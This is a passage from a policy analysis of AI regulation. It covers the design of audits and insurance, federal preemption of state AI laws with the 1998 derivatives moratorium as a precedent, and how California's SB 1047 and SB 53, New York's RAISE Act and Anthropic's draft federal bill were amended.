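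A legislature could keep private auditors but have the state assign and pay them, as in Gujarat, using a fee on developers. A long fixed term, which Illinois's audit rules lack, would also help.

### Insurance and supervised self-regulation

LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to check carefully and charge risky companies more. Mandatory insurance also addresses a weakness in ordinary liability. A company worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay for only 5 percent of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful.

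But insurers have the same trouble with very large losses. Thomas notes that the whole pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. That is half the property damage that counts as a catastrophe under the state AI laws. Government has to provide cover above that level. Insurers have also struggled to judge digital risks. Cybersecurity insurers failed for decades before they reduced their customers' risk, and they did so largely by requiring long-established precautions such as prompt software updates. Insurers may therefore be better at stopping careless practices than at working out which precautions a new frontier model requires.

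Thomas prefers a *supervised self-regulatory organisation*, in which an industry writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's oversight. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Membership is compulsory. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve major rule changes and can reverse minor ones within 60 days. FINRA can examine firms, fine them and ban them from the business, and its $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees.

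For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every large developer to join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which most of the leading developers already belong. The Forum would write the rules, which could include minimum testing periods, outside audits and extra tests for any model that scored above a set level on a biological weapons benchmark. It could suspend a model released in violation of the rules. It could also pay market salaries, and rivals could agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law.

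This would be much closer to binding oversight than the Accord. The danger is that the companies would capture the body, since each would have a seat on its board. FINRA's members are numerous and mostly small, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with a lot of political influence. Finance has had such failures too. After a price-fixing scandal among Nasdaq dealers in 1994, the SEC required more outsiders on governing boards. Thomas would add independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to overrule the industry. He also argues that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000. But creating the body would take an act of Congress.

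### When promises lead to law

Voluntary commitments can take effect much sooner than laws. The Accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors within about three months of signing. If they meet that deadline, their auditors will be in place a year before Illinois's mandatory audits begin.

Legislators can also draw a law's text from a voluntary commitment. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks, and sixteen months later California required large developers to do so. Crowell & Moring find many of the Accord's principles in the FRONTIER Act. When companies have already tried a practice, legislators can see roughly what it costs, and opponents find it harder to argue that nobody could comply.

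A law based on a voluntary commitment can keep the commitment's limits. SB 53 did so by leaving the framework's content to the developer. If a legislature took its audit rules from the Accord, the company would still choose the auditor.

Legislators could pass a law that makes the Accord's terms compulsory if any signatory misses a deadline or withdraws. The commitments could then start as quickly as any voluntary promise and still have legal backing. Companies that kept their commitments would face no new duties, but they could no longer drop them when a competitor pulled ahead.

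## Moving the decision to another authority

Opponents of a measure can argue that a different authority should decide, without having to argue that the measure is wrong. They can also ask a legislature to bar the first authority from acting in the meantime. Oversight then has to wait for the second authority, which may be slower, friendlier to the institution being overseen or under no duty to act.

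Moving a decision can also be right, as when a state is regulating something that mostly happens outside its borders or an agency is going beyond the powers its legislature gave it. The key test is whether a new rule replaces the old one. If Congress overrides a state's audit law, it changes who oversees the companies if it requires audits itself, but ends the required audits if it puts nothing in the law's place.

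Reducing the number of authorities that can act makes oversight less likely, even if the remaining one is no friendlier to the company than the rest. Suppose Congress and ten states each have a 10 percent chance a year of passing a law that would bind a company. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69 percent. If Congress bars the states from acting, the chance falls to 10 percent. In the earlier formula, W = V/(r + h), with V still $1 billion and r still 0.10, lowering h from 0.69 to 0.10 raises the value of staying free of oversight from about $1.3 billion to $5 billion. This assumes that the legislatures decide independently and that one state's law would bind the company as tightly as a federal law.

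### Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission

A *derivative* is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. Companies trade some derivatives on exchanges and arrange others, called *over-the-counter* derivatives, privately with a dealer, usually a large bank. Many over-the-counter derivatives are *swaps*, in which two parties exchange streams of payments.

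On 7 May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures contracts, asked for public comment on over-the-counter derivatives. The agency, then chaired by Brooksley Born, proposed no rules. It had exempted most swaps from its regulations in 1993, and it now asked whether the market's growth called for changes in areas such as record-keeping, reporting, capital and fraud. It said it expected any new burdens to apply only to new contracts.

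Three more powerful officials objected the same day: Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC Chairman Arthur Levitt. In a joint statement they expressed "grave concerns about this action and its possible consequences". They questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction and feared its request would make the legal status of some contracts less certain. In June they asked Congress to stop the CFTC from acting.

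In September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose derivatives had a face value of more than $1 trillion, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue in which fourteen banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion. Congress still passed the moratorium. Section 760 of a spending act signed on 21 October barred the CFTC from proposing or issuing new restrictions on swaps until 30 March 1999.

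The question went to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. The group could recommend rules but not write them, and the agencies that had objected held three of its four seats. Born left the CFTC in June 1999. That November the group, which now included her successor, published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act*. It unanimously recommended that Congress exclude most financial swaps between large, sophisticated parties from the law the CFTC enforced.

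Congress did so in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which became law in December 2000 as part of another spending act. The Act also barred the SEC from writing preventive rules for swaps based on securities, although the SEC could still pursue fraud. It overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to swaps. Bank supervisors could still examine dealers that were banks, but Congress created no general duty to report trades or hold collateral against losses, so nothing replaced the rules the CFTC had been asking about.

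In July 2010, more than twelve years after Born's request, the Dodd-Frank Act gave the CFTC and the SEC authority over swaps. It required dealers to register and report their trades, and it required many swaps to go through a clearing house, which stands between the two parties and collects collateral from both. Compulsory clearing began in March 2013.

### The argument from legal certainty

The objectors had a serious legal point. Federal law generally required people to trade futures on a regulated exchange, and a court might refuse to enforce a futures contract made anywhere else. Nobody had settled whether swaps were futures, and the CFTC had exempted them in 1993 without deciding. If it started to regulate swaps, it would imply that at least some of them were futures.

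Suppose a bank agrees to pay a company 5 percent a year on $100 million, and the company agrees to pay the bank the market interest rate on the same amount. If the market rate rises to 7 percent, the company owes the bank a net $2 million a year. It could avoid paying by persuading a court that the swap was an illegal future. Banks had already lost hundreds of millions of pounds on unenforceable swaps in Britain, after the country's highest court ruled in 1991 that local councils had no power to make them.

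But Congress could have provided legal certainty and kept oversight. It only had to declare that a swap between sophisticated parties was enforceable even if they made it off an exchange. The 2000 Act contained a protection of that kind, and Dodd-Frank kept one, in a section headed "Legal certainty for swaps", while giving regulators new powers.

Greenspan also objected to the regulation itself. He told Congress in July 1998 that, apart from supervising dealers for safety and soundness, it was "unnecessary" to regulate derivatives that professionals negotiated privately. A law that solved only the legal problem would therefore not have satisfied him. He stated this objection openly, so there is no reason to treat the legal argument as a cover for it.

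### How much of the 2008 crisis came from these contracts

Over-the-counter derivatives had a face value of about $95 trillion worldwide when the 2000 Act passed and about $673 trillion by June 2008. Face value greatly exaggerates the amount at risk, because the parties to a swap exchange only payments calculated from it, not the full sum.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in 2011 that these derivatives "contributed significantly to this crisis". Its majority gave three reasons. *Credit default swaps*, which pay out if a borrower defaults, had encouraged investors to buy risky mortgage securities. They had also let investors place many bets on the same mortgages. Finally, the insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold large amounts of this protection without setting aside enough money to cover the payouts. When the housing market fell, AIG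 needed a rescue, to which the government eventually committed more than $180 billion.

Four of the ten commissioners dissented. Three of them listed ten essential causes of the crisis, starting with a global credit bubble, and did not include a lack of derivatives regulation. The fourth mainly blamed government housing policy. Even the majority treated derivatives as one of several causes, including reckless lending, excessive borrowing by banks and failures of supervision.

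Even if nobody had stopped Born's agency, the CFTC, it might have written weak rules or lost in court over its jurisdiction. Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that he had been "partially" wrong, but that the original debate had concerned interest-rate and currency swaps, which caused much less trouble than credit default swaps. But the CFTC had asked about reporting and capital, both of which mattered at AIG. Blocking the agency removed a chance to find the problem early, though nobody can say how large that chance was.

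### Bans on state AI laws with nothing in their place

Since 2025, the main American dispute over who should oversee AI has been between the states and the federal government. The attempts to restrict state laws differ most in what they would put in their place:

| Attempt | Federal replacement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
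| Ban in the annual defence bill, late 2025 | None | Failed |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | No binding duties | In force, but cannot itself repeal a state law |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Safety duties, with a three-year ban on state development laws | Split into separate bills |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement, July 2026 | No new duties | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety duties, audits and emergency orders, with no end date on the ban | One sponsor is rewriting it |

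The ten-year moratorium failed after opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer groups and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Four months after the Senate vote, President Trump and House Republican leaders tried to put a ban on state AI regulation in the defence bill, which many legislators feel obliged to pass. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes the consumer group Public Citizen's objection that the ban would remove state protections "without putting any federal guardrails in place". The defence bill passed without the ban.

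Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws also lost eligibility for part of a federal broadband grant programme. A president can't cancel a state law by order, but a state with a strong case may still give way because a lawsuit is expensive or because it wants the broadband money. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

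In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Federal Trade Commission followed in July with a proposed statement. Its central claim, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), is that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Courts accept implied preemption when a company can't obey both a federal and a state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress intended. But Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The commission would have to find the conflict in older statutes, such as the ban on deceptive business practices, and courts wouldn't have to agree.

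### Utah's HB 286

The federal government also intervened against a single bill, Utah's HB 286, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. The bill covered much the same companies as the three state frontier laws. It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan, report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days and, if they ran a large chatbot that minors were likely to use, publish a child protection plan. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

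The bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 a White House office wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The Senate did not pass the bill.

Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says that HB 286 "died in the Senate" and credits the White House with helping to stop it, but reports no vote. Keith writes that Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, withdrew it. Both accounts can be true because a withdrawn bill also dies, but they don't show that Utah's senators voted it down. The timing suggests that the letter mattered but does not prove that the bill would have passed without it.

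The letter fails the first of the three tests for a sincere objection, because an official who calls a bill unfixable names no change that would satisfy them. This doesn't prove bad faith, since the White House believed that AI rules should be national, and someone who believes that has no reason to suggest a better state rule. But in February 2026 there was no national rule for frontier developers, so stopping HB 286 left Utah with neither a state rule nor a national one.

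Fiefia accepts part of the case for moving the decision. He told a panel in December that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Under that division, much of HB 286 would belong in a federal law. But he objects to giving up the state's authority before a federal law is in effect.

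### The June draft and its three-year freeze

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first serious proposal to replace state AI laws instead of just removing them. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use the models.

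In return, federal law would have required companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and undergo an audit twice a year. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), they would also have had to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

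Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported instead that the draft would not override those laws. It more likely would, given the statement from Trahan's office and the conclusion of the law firm DLA Piper, in *US Federal*, that the wording could reach all three.

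The line between development and use is hard to draw. A state law forbidding chatbots from encouraging self-harm seems to regulate use, but a developer may have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue in court that the law regulates development. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The draft's exceptions for general laws and for rules on models already in use would help a state defend its law, but the state would still have to pay its legal costs.

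*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft act. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The drafters had asked for comments before filing a bill, so the rejection came when changes were easiest to make.

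They then split the draft into separate bills. As one bill, it might have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Splitting it let the less disputed parts move ahead, and the House Science Committee approved several of them in July. The safety rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan and four other sponsors.

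### What the FRONTIER Act would remove and replace

The three-year limit comes from the June draft, whose freeze would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. People often attach this limit to the wrong text. Keith, for example, reports that Fiefia criticised a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act", saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Section 9 of the later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no end date, so its ban would last until Congress changed it. That ban would last longer than the June draft's freeze but restrict fewer kinds of state law.

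Section 9(b) provides that no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning openness about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still pass general laws, regulate people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. A court might read the word "new" as sparing laws that states had already passed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the kind of law the clause targets.

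HB 286 would have lost its general safety plan and incident reports. Its child protection plan would probably have survived under the exception for minors. The whistleblowers' right to sue might also have survived, since it falls outside the three areas.

On paper, the FRONTIER Act passes the replacement test because it would give the federal government more power than it takes from the states. Large developers would need a yearly audit, and the very largest would also need a licensed outside body to continually assess whether their safety measures were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation in total. States would lose the power to write these rules, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and bring cases.

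The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one that the company used only internally. This is the power that state laws lack most. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary found that the danger continued. A company that disobeyed could face fines of $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison.

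But this would also create a new veto point. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so if the Secretary declined to act, nobody else in the federal government could act on that ground. Developers have a reasonable case for a single route, because they would know whose order they had to obey and how to challenge it, but the public would depend heavily on one political appointee.

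The bill could also leave a period when neither New York's framework rules nor the federal ones apply. Section 9 sets no start date, and a federal law without one normally takes effect when the president signs it, but large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks and arrange their first audits. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, New York could lose the power to enforce its framework rules that day, and the federal ones might not apply until 1 March 2028. Congress could close the gap by adding a sentence that delays the ban until the federal duties begin.

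Coverage could also shrink over time. The bill would let a Commerce official raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies it covers. Raising them makes sense if cheaper training brings harmless models under the law. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the official could not extend the law to cover those models, and states could not fill the gap with their own safety rules in the three areas.

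On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan released an outline of a version with a floor, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will need to reintroduce any version in January unless it passes before then.

### One reporting rule under a ceiling and under a floor

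The effect of a federal law on New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident would depend heavily on the kind of preemption. Congress could, for example, combine the June draft's ordinary deadline of 15 days with the FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident, which includes any unauthorised access to a model's weights. New York's law counts the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury.

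A company discovers two incidents on 1 March. In one, a model has caused serious injuries, but the danger is over, so the draft's 24-hour deadline doesn't apply. In the other, someone has copied a model's weights and nobody has been hurt. The company would have to report by these dates:

| Incident | New York law alone | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model causes serious injuries | 4 March | 16 March | 4 March to New York, 16 March to the federal government |
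| Thief copies the weights, nobody hurt | No report | 16 March | 16 March |

Under the ceiling, the company reports the injuries twelve days later but also files a report of the theft that New York would never have received. A ceiling can therefore improve on a state law in some ways while weakening it in others. Under the floor, the company files both the earlier injury report and the theft report, but it has to report the injuries twice.

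The example also shows why "more protective" is hard to apply. New York's law has the shorter deadline but the federal law has the wider definition, so someone comparing them as a whole could reasonably consider either more protective. If a court decided that the federal law was more protective overall, New York would lose its 72-hour rule even if the federal law were only a floor. The table assumes that officials compare the laws one duty at a time, and Congress would need to write that requirement into the statute.

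### How much the patchwork costs

The main argument for a federal ceiling on state AI rules is that companies can't work efficiently under fifty different sets of rules. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says such a patchwork "could disrupt innovation at a time that's very critical to its development".

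Supporters of this argument often count bills. CCIA, the trade group that asked Connecticut's governor for a veto, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The number of bills introduced is a poor measure of what companies have to obey, because fewer than one in eight became law. The 131 laws cover many subjects. Only three states had frontier safety laws by December 2026, and those laws are very similar.

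The best-known cost estimate also comes from CCIA. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure mostly reflects forecast economic growth rather than what companies spend on compliance. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and wasn't produced by an independent body. It also covers state AI laws in general, so Congress can't use it to judge the benefit of a narrow ban like the FRONTIER Act's.

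Complying with a few similar state laws is a small burden for frontier developers, but it could become a serious one if many states passed laws that differed more. As an invented example, suppose one state's law costs a developer $2 million a year, and 80 percent of the work also counts towards every other state's law. Three such laws would cost $2.8 million a year and fifty would cost $21.6 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, about the smallest that has the heavier duties, those costs would be 0.6 percent and 4.3 percent of revenue. A real estimate would need the companies' own records.

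When state laws differ only in strictness, a company can usually satisfy them all by meeting the strictest one. For example, a company that reports every incident to California within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Laws that contradict each other are a much bigger problem, because a company cannot obey both.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, complained at the December panel that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the collection of personal information they could use to do it. His complaint is fair, but the FRONTIER Act would not resolve it, because the bill leaves states free to protect minors, including through age checks. Schruers also worried about smaller businesses. The frontier laws mostly don't apply to them, although other state AI laws may.

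A federal floor would give every state's residents the same minimum protection, including those in states with no frontier law, and would replace weaker state laws. Strict states could still add duties, so companies would still face some differences between states. The floor would not settle contradictions between two states' laws unless one of them also conflicted with the federal law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thinks Congress could avoid much of this by matching the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own. Ordinary preemption would then deal with direct conflicts.

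Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, warned in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", because states keep passing different laws. That is a good reason for Congress to write a national standard soon, but a weaker reason to stop the states before it has written one, because state laws create much of the pressure on Congress and the companies to agree on a standard.

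## Weakening a bill while it is being written

A legislature can have clear authority over an industry and still pass a law that changes very little. A bill's strength depends mostly on six things: whom it covers, what counts as harm, who the overseer is, whether the overseer can act before harm occurs, how much someone has to prove, and how large the penalty is. A weakness in one can make the others almost useless.

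Suppose a law carries a fine of $100 million, and the overseer has a 50 percent chance of discovering a violation and a 60 percent chance of then proving it. A company that breaks the law expects to lose 0.5 × 0.6 × $100 million = $30 million. If obeying costs $20 million, obeying is cheaper. Suppose an amendment then raises the standard of proof, so that the overseer can prove only 20 percent of the violations it discovers. The fine is still $100 million, but the expected loss falls to $10 million, so a company that cares only about money will break the law.

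A single digit in a law's computing threshold can determine whether a model is covered. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25 training operations, while the American state laws start at 10^26. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The estimates may miss newer models, because companies often keep secret how much computing they use in training.

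### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The legislature passed an amended version in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year, and Newsom signed it. The table compares SB 1047 as introduced (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024), the version Newsom vetoed (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), and SB 53.

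| Part | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed and vetoed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations, or with similar performance; operators of large computing clusters | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train, and some modified versions; cluster operators; auditors | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
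| Harm | Mass casualties from weapons such as nerve gas or engineered viruses; $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or from a model's own crimes | Much the same, with exceptions such as harm from information already in public | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Overseer | A new Frontier Model Division and the Attorney General | The Attorney General, and an existing agency working with a new board | The Attorney General; another state office receives reports |
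| Power before harm | Fines for any violation; injunctions only after harm or in imminent danger | Injunctions for any violation; fines only after harm or in imminent danger | Fines for breaking the developer's own framework |
| Standard for the developer | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or take extra precautions | Take reasonable care against unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and follow it |
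| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, then 30 percent | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

Under the first version of the bill, a developer that couldn't rule out a hazardous capability could train its model, but it had to secure the model, build in a way to shut it down, follow official guidance and certify its compliance every year. Few developers could honestly have ruled out such a capability in a general-purpose model, so most would probably have had all of these duties. The final version instead required reasonable care, a standard courts already use in negligence cases.

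Under the August text, the Attorney General would no longer have been able to fine a developer merely for ignoring its safety protocol before any harm occurred, but would have gained the power to ask a court to make the developer follow it. The text also based the maximum fine on the cost of computing power for training, instead of all development costs except labour. If a company spent $250 million on developing a model, excluding labour, and $100 million of that went on computing power for training, the maximum first fine fell from $25 million to $10 million.

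SB 53 is stronger than the vetoed bill in one way, because the Attorney General can fine a developer for violating its own framework before anyone has been hurt. But the vetoed bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such ban, and developers write the frameworks they are judged against. The fine for violating a framework is at most $1 million, while the vetoed bill allowed up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train.

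The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. Under the February text, developers had 72 hours to report any "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that a model engaged in without a user's request. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified. The version that passed covered only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have argued that the break-in didn't qualify. Under SB 53, OpenAI had no duty to report it.

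### Who asked for the changes to SB 1047

The clearest removal from the bill was the Frontier Model Division. It would have issued safety standards, reviewed developers' certificates, accredited outside auditors and advised the Attorney General on violations. Fees on developers would have paid for it.

Anthropic objected to the Division's role. In a July 2024 letter headed "Support if Amended", the company asked legislators to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence, under which a company chooses its own precautions and faces liability if a catastrophe follows. Anthropic argued that safety methods were too new for officials to prescribe them well.

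In August Wiener removed the Division, restricted fines to cases of harm or imminent danger, and replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that he said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. He said in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) that he had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders", though he had not made every change people requested.

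Wiener moved some of the Division's work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing body whose rules would need approval from a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The Division could have offered auditors only optional guidance, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, whereas the agency's audit rules would be binding. Anthropic (2024) listed this change among its remaining concerns in a second letter that month. But the final bill dropped the fees that would have funded the Division, so the agency would have had to pay for expertise from the ordinary state budget.

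Legislators, not companies, proposed several of the other changes. In its analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly committee recommended compulsory outside audits from 2028, yearly updates to the definition of a covered model, and an end to the exemption for developers that had judged their models safe. By the time the bill passed, the audits were due to start in 2026. Legislators added the audits, one of the bill's strongest duties, while companies were asking for a narrower bill.

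Anthropic did well on the three tests for a sincere objection. It named its conditions, proposed amendments that would meet them, and wrote to Newsom after the August changes that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, quotes the letter in its comparison of company positions. The institute also reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk of xAI supported it. OpenAI argued that duties such as outside evaluation and incident reporting would put American companies at a disadvantage.

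No amendment of this kind could have satisfied every opponent. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hold back investment and weaken America's lead in technology. After the August changes, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the legislators for adding flexibility but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Wiener could not have met an objection to the bill's whole approach by editing clauses.

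### The reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where people used a model, and so applied strict standards to basic functions as well as to critical decisions. He asked for rules based on evidence, but agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and said a California-only law might be justified.

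An amendment had strengthened the governor's first objection. The February text covered models that performed as well as those above the computing threshold, however little they cost. Legislators later added the $100 million condition, probably to reassure startups, and this took cheap but capable models out of the bill. The concession to one group of critics helped give the governor a reason for his veto. He would still have had a point under the February text, because it would have missed a small model built only for designing viruses.

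SB 53 doesn't meet either of Newsom's objections. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, however people use them, and puts most of its duties on companies with high revenue. CSIS notes that a clause dropped from SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. Newsom signed SB 53 despite the same gap in coverage, so the gap alone can't explain why he vetoed the earlier bill. The gap does less damage in a law that mostly requires disclosure, because the developers it doesn't cover escape fewer duties.

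Newsom could also cite expert advice. After the veto, he commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, and *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented SB 53 as putting the report's recommendations into law. The report also favoured third-party evaluations. Legislators added a requirement for an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill reached Newsom. The signed law only requires developers to disclose whether they used one.

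### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The amendments it later agreed with Governor Hochul brought the act close to SB 53, and they changed its force in both directions:

| Part | As passed in June 2025 | As finally amended |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train, and smaller models distilled from them for over $5 million | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
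| Harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; adds loss of control over a model |
| Overseer | The Attorney General | The Attorney General and a new state office |
| Power before harm | Ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban; fines for breaking disclosure and framework duties |
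| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

*Distillation* means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. CSIS suggests that New York's legislators removed the bill's clause on distillation because developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models. That was a good reason to write a broader rule, but they didn't write one, and the final act covers fewer such models.

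Early versions of the act also required outside evaluation and protected whistleblowers, but the signed text did neither. CSIS reports fierce opposition to the evaluation requirement and calls the loss of whistleblower protection a missed opportunity.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the trade groups Tech:NYC and CCIA urged Hochul to veto the act, and another industry group, the AI Alliance, objected to its scope. Hochul had wanted more specific rules. New York's amendments created a specialist office paid for by developers, like the one California's legislators had removed from SB 1047. The new office is hard to describe as a concession to industry, since the groups that wanted a veto were not asking for another regulator.

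### Anthropic's draft federal bill

By 2026, AI companies were sending Congress their own plans for regulation. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week. Anthropic went further and wrote a bill. Politico revealed the draft on 16 October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises it.

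Developers would have to test their models, publish their safety plans and test results, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the department would examine each developer regularly. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to tell the department.

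Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously hurting more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

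Companies often give legislators draft text, and Anthropic gave an ordinary reason for doing so. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that policymakers had wanted to see what the company's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, would look like as a bill. But whoever writes the first draft decides what everyone else has to argue about. The blogger Zvi, who reproduced Cimino's statement and replied to it, objected that a draft is an opening request, so a company that starts with a compromise will probably end up with something weaker.

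### Two harms under Anthropic's threshold

Suppose an evaluator learns that criminals are about to use a model to attack a chain of hospitals, and expects the attack to kill or seriously injure 20 people and cause $600 million in damage. A cyberattack is one of the three listed risks, but a judge could not block the model because both figures are below the limits of 50 people and $1 billion. A harm has to pass one limit or the other, so the two figures can't be combined. SB 53 counts only the harm from a single incident. If the draft worked the same way, five such attacks would not qualify either, even though they would kill or seriously injure 100 people and cause $3 billion in damage in total.

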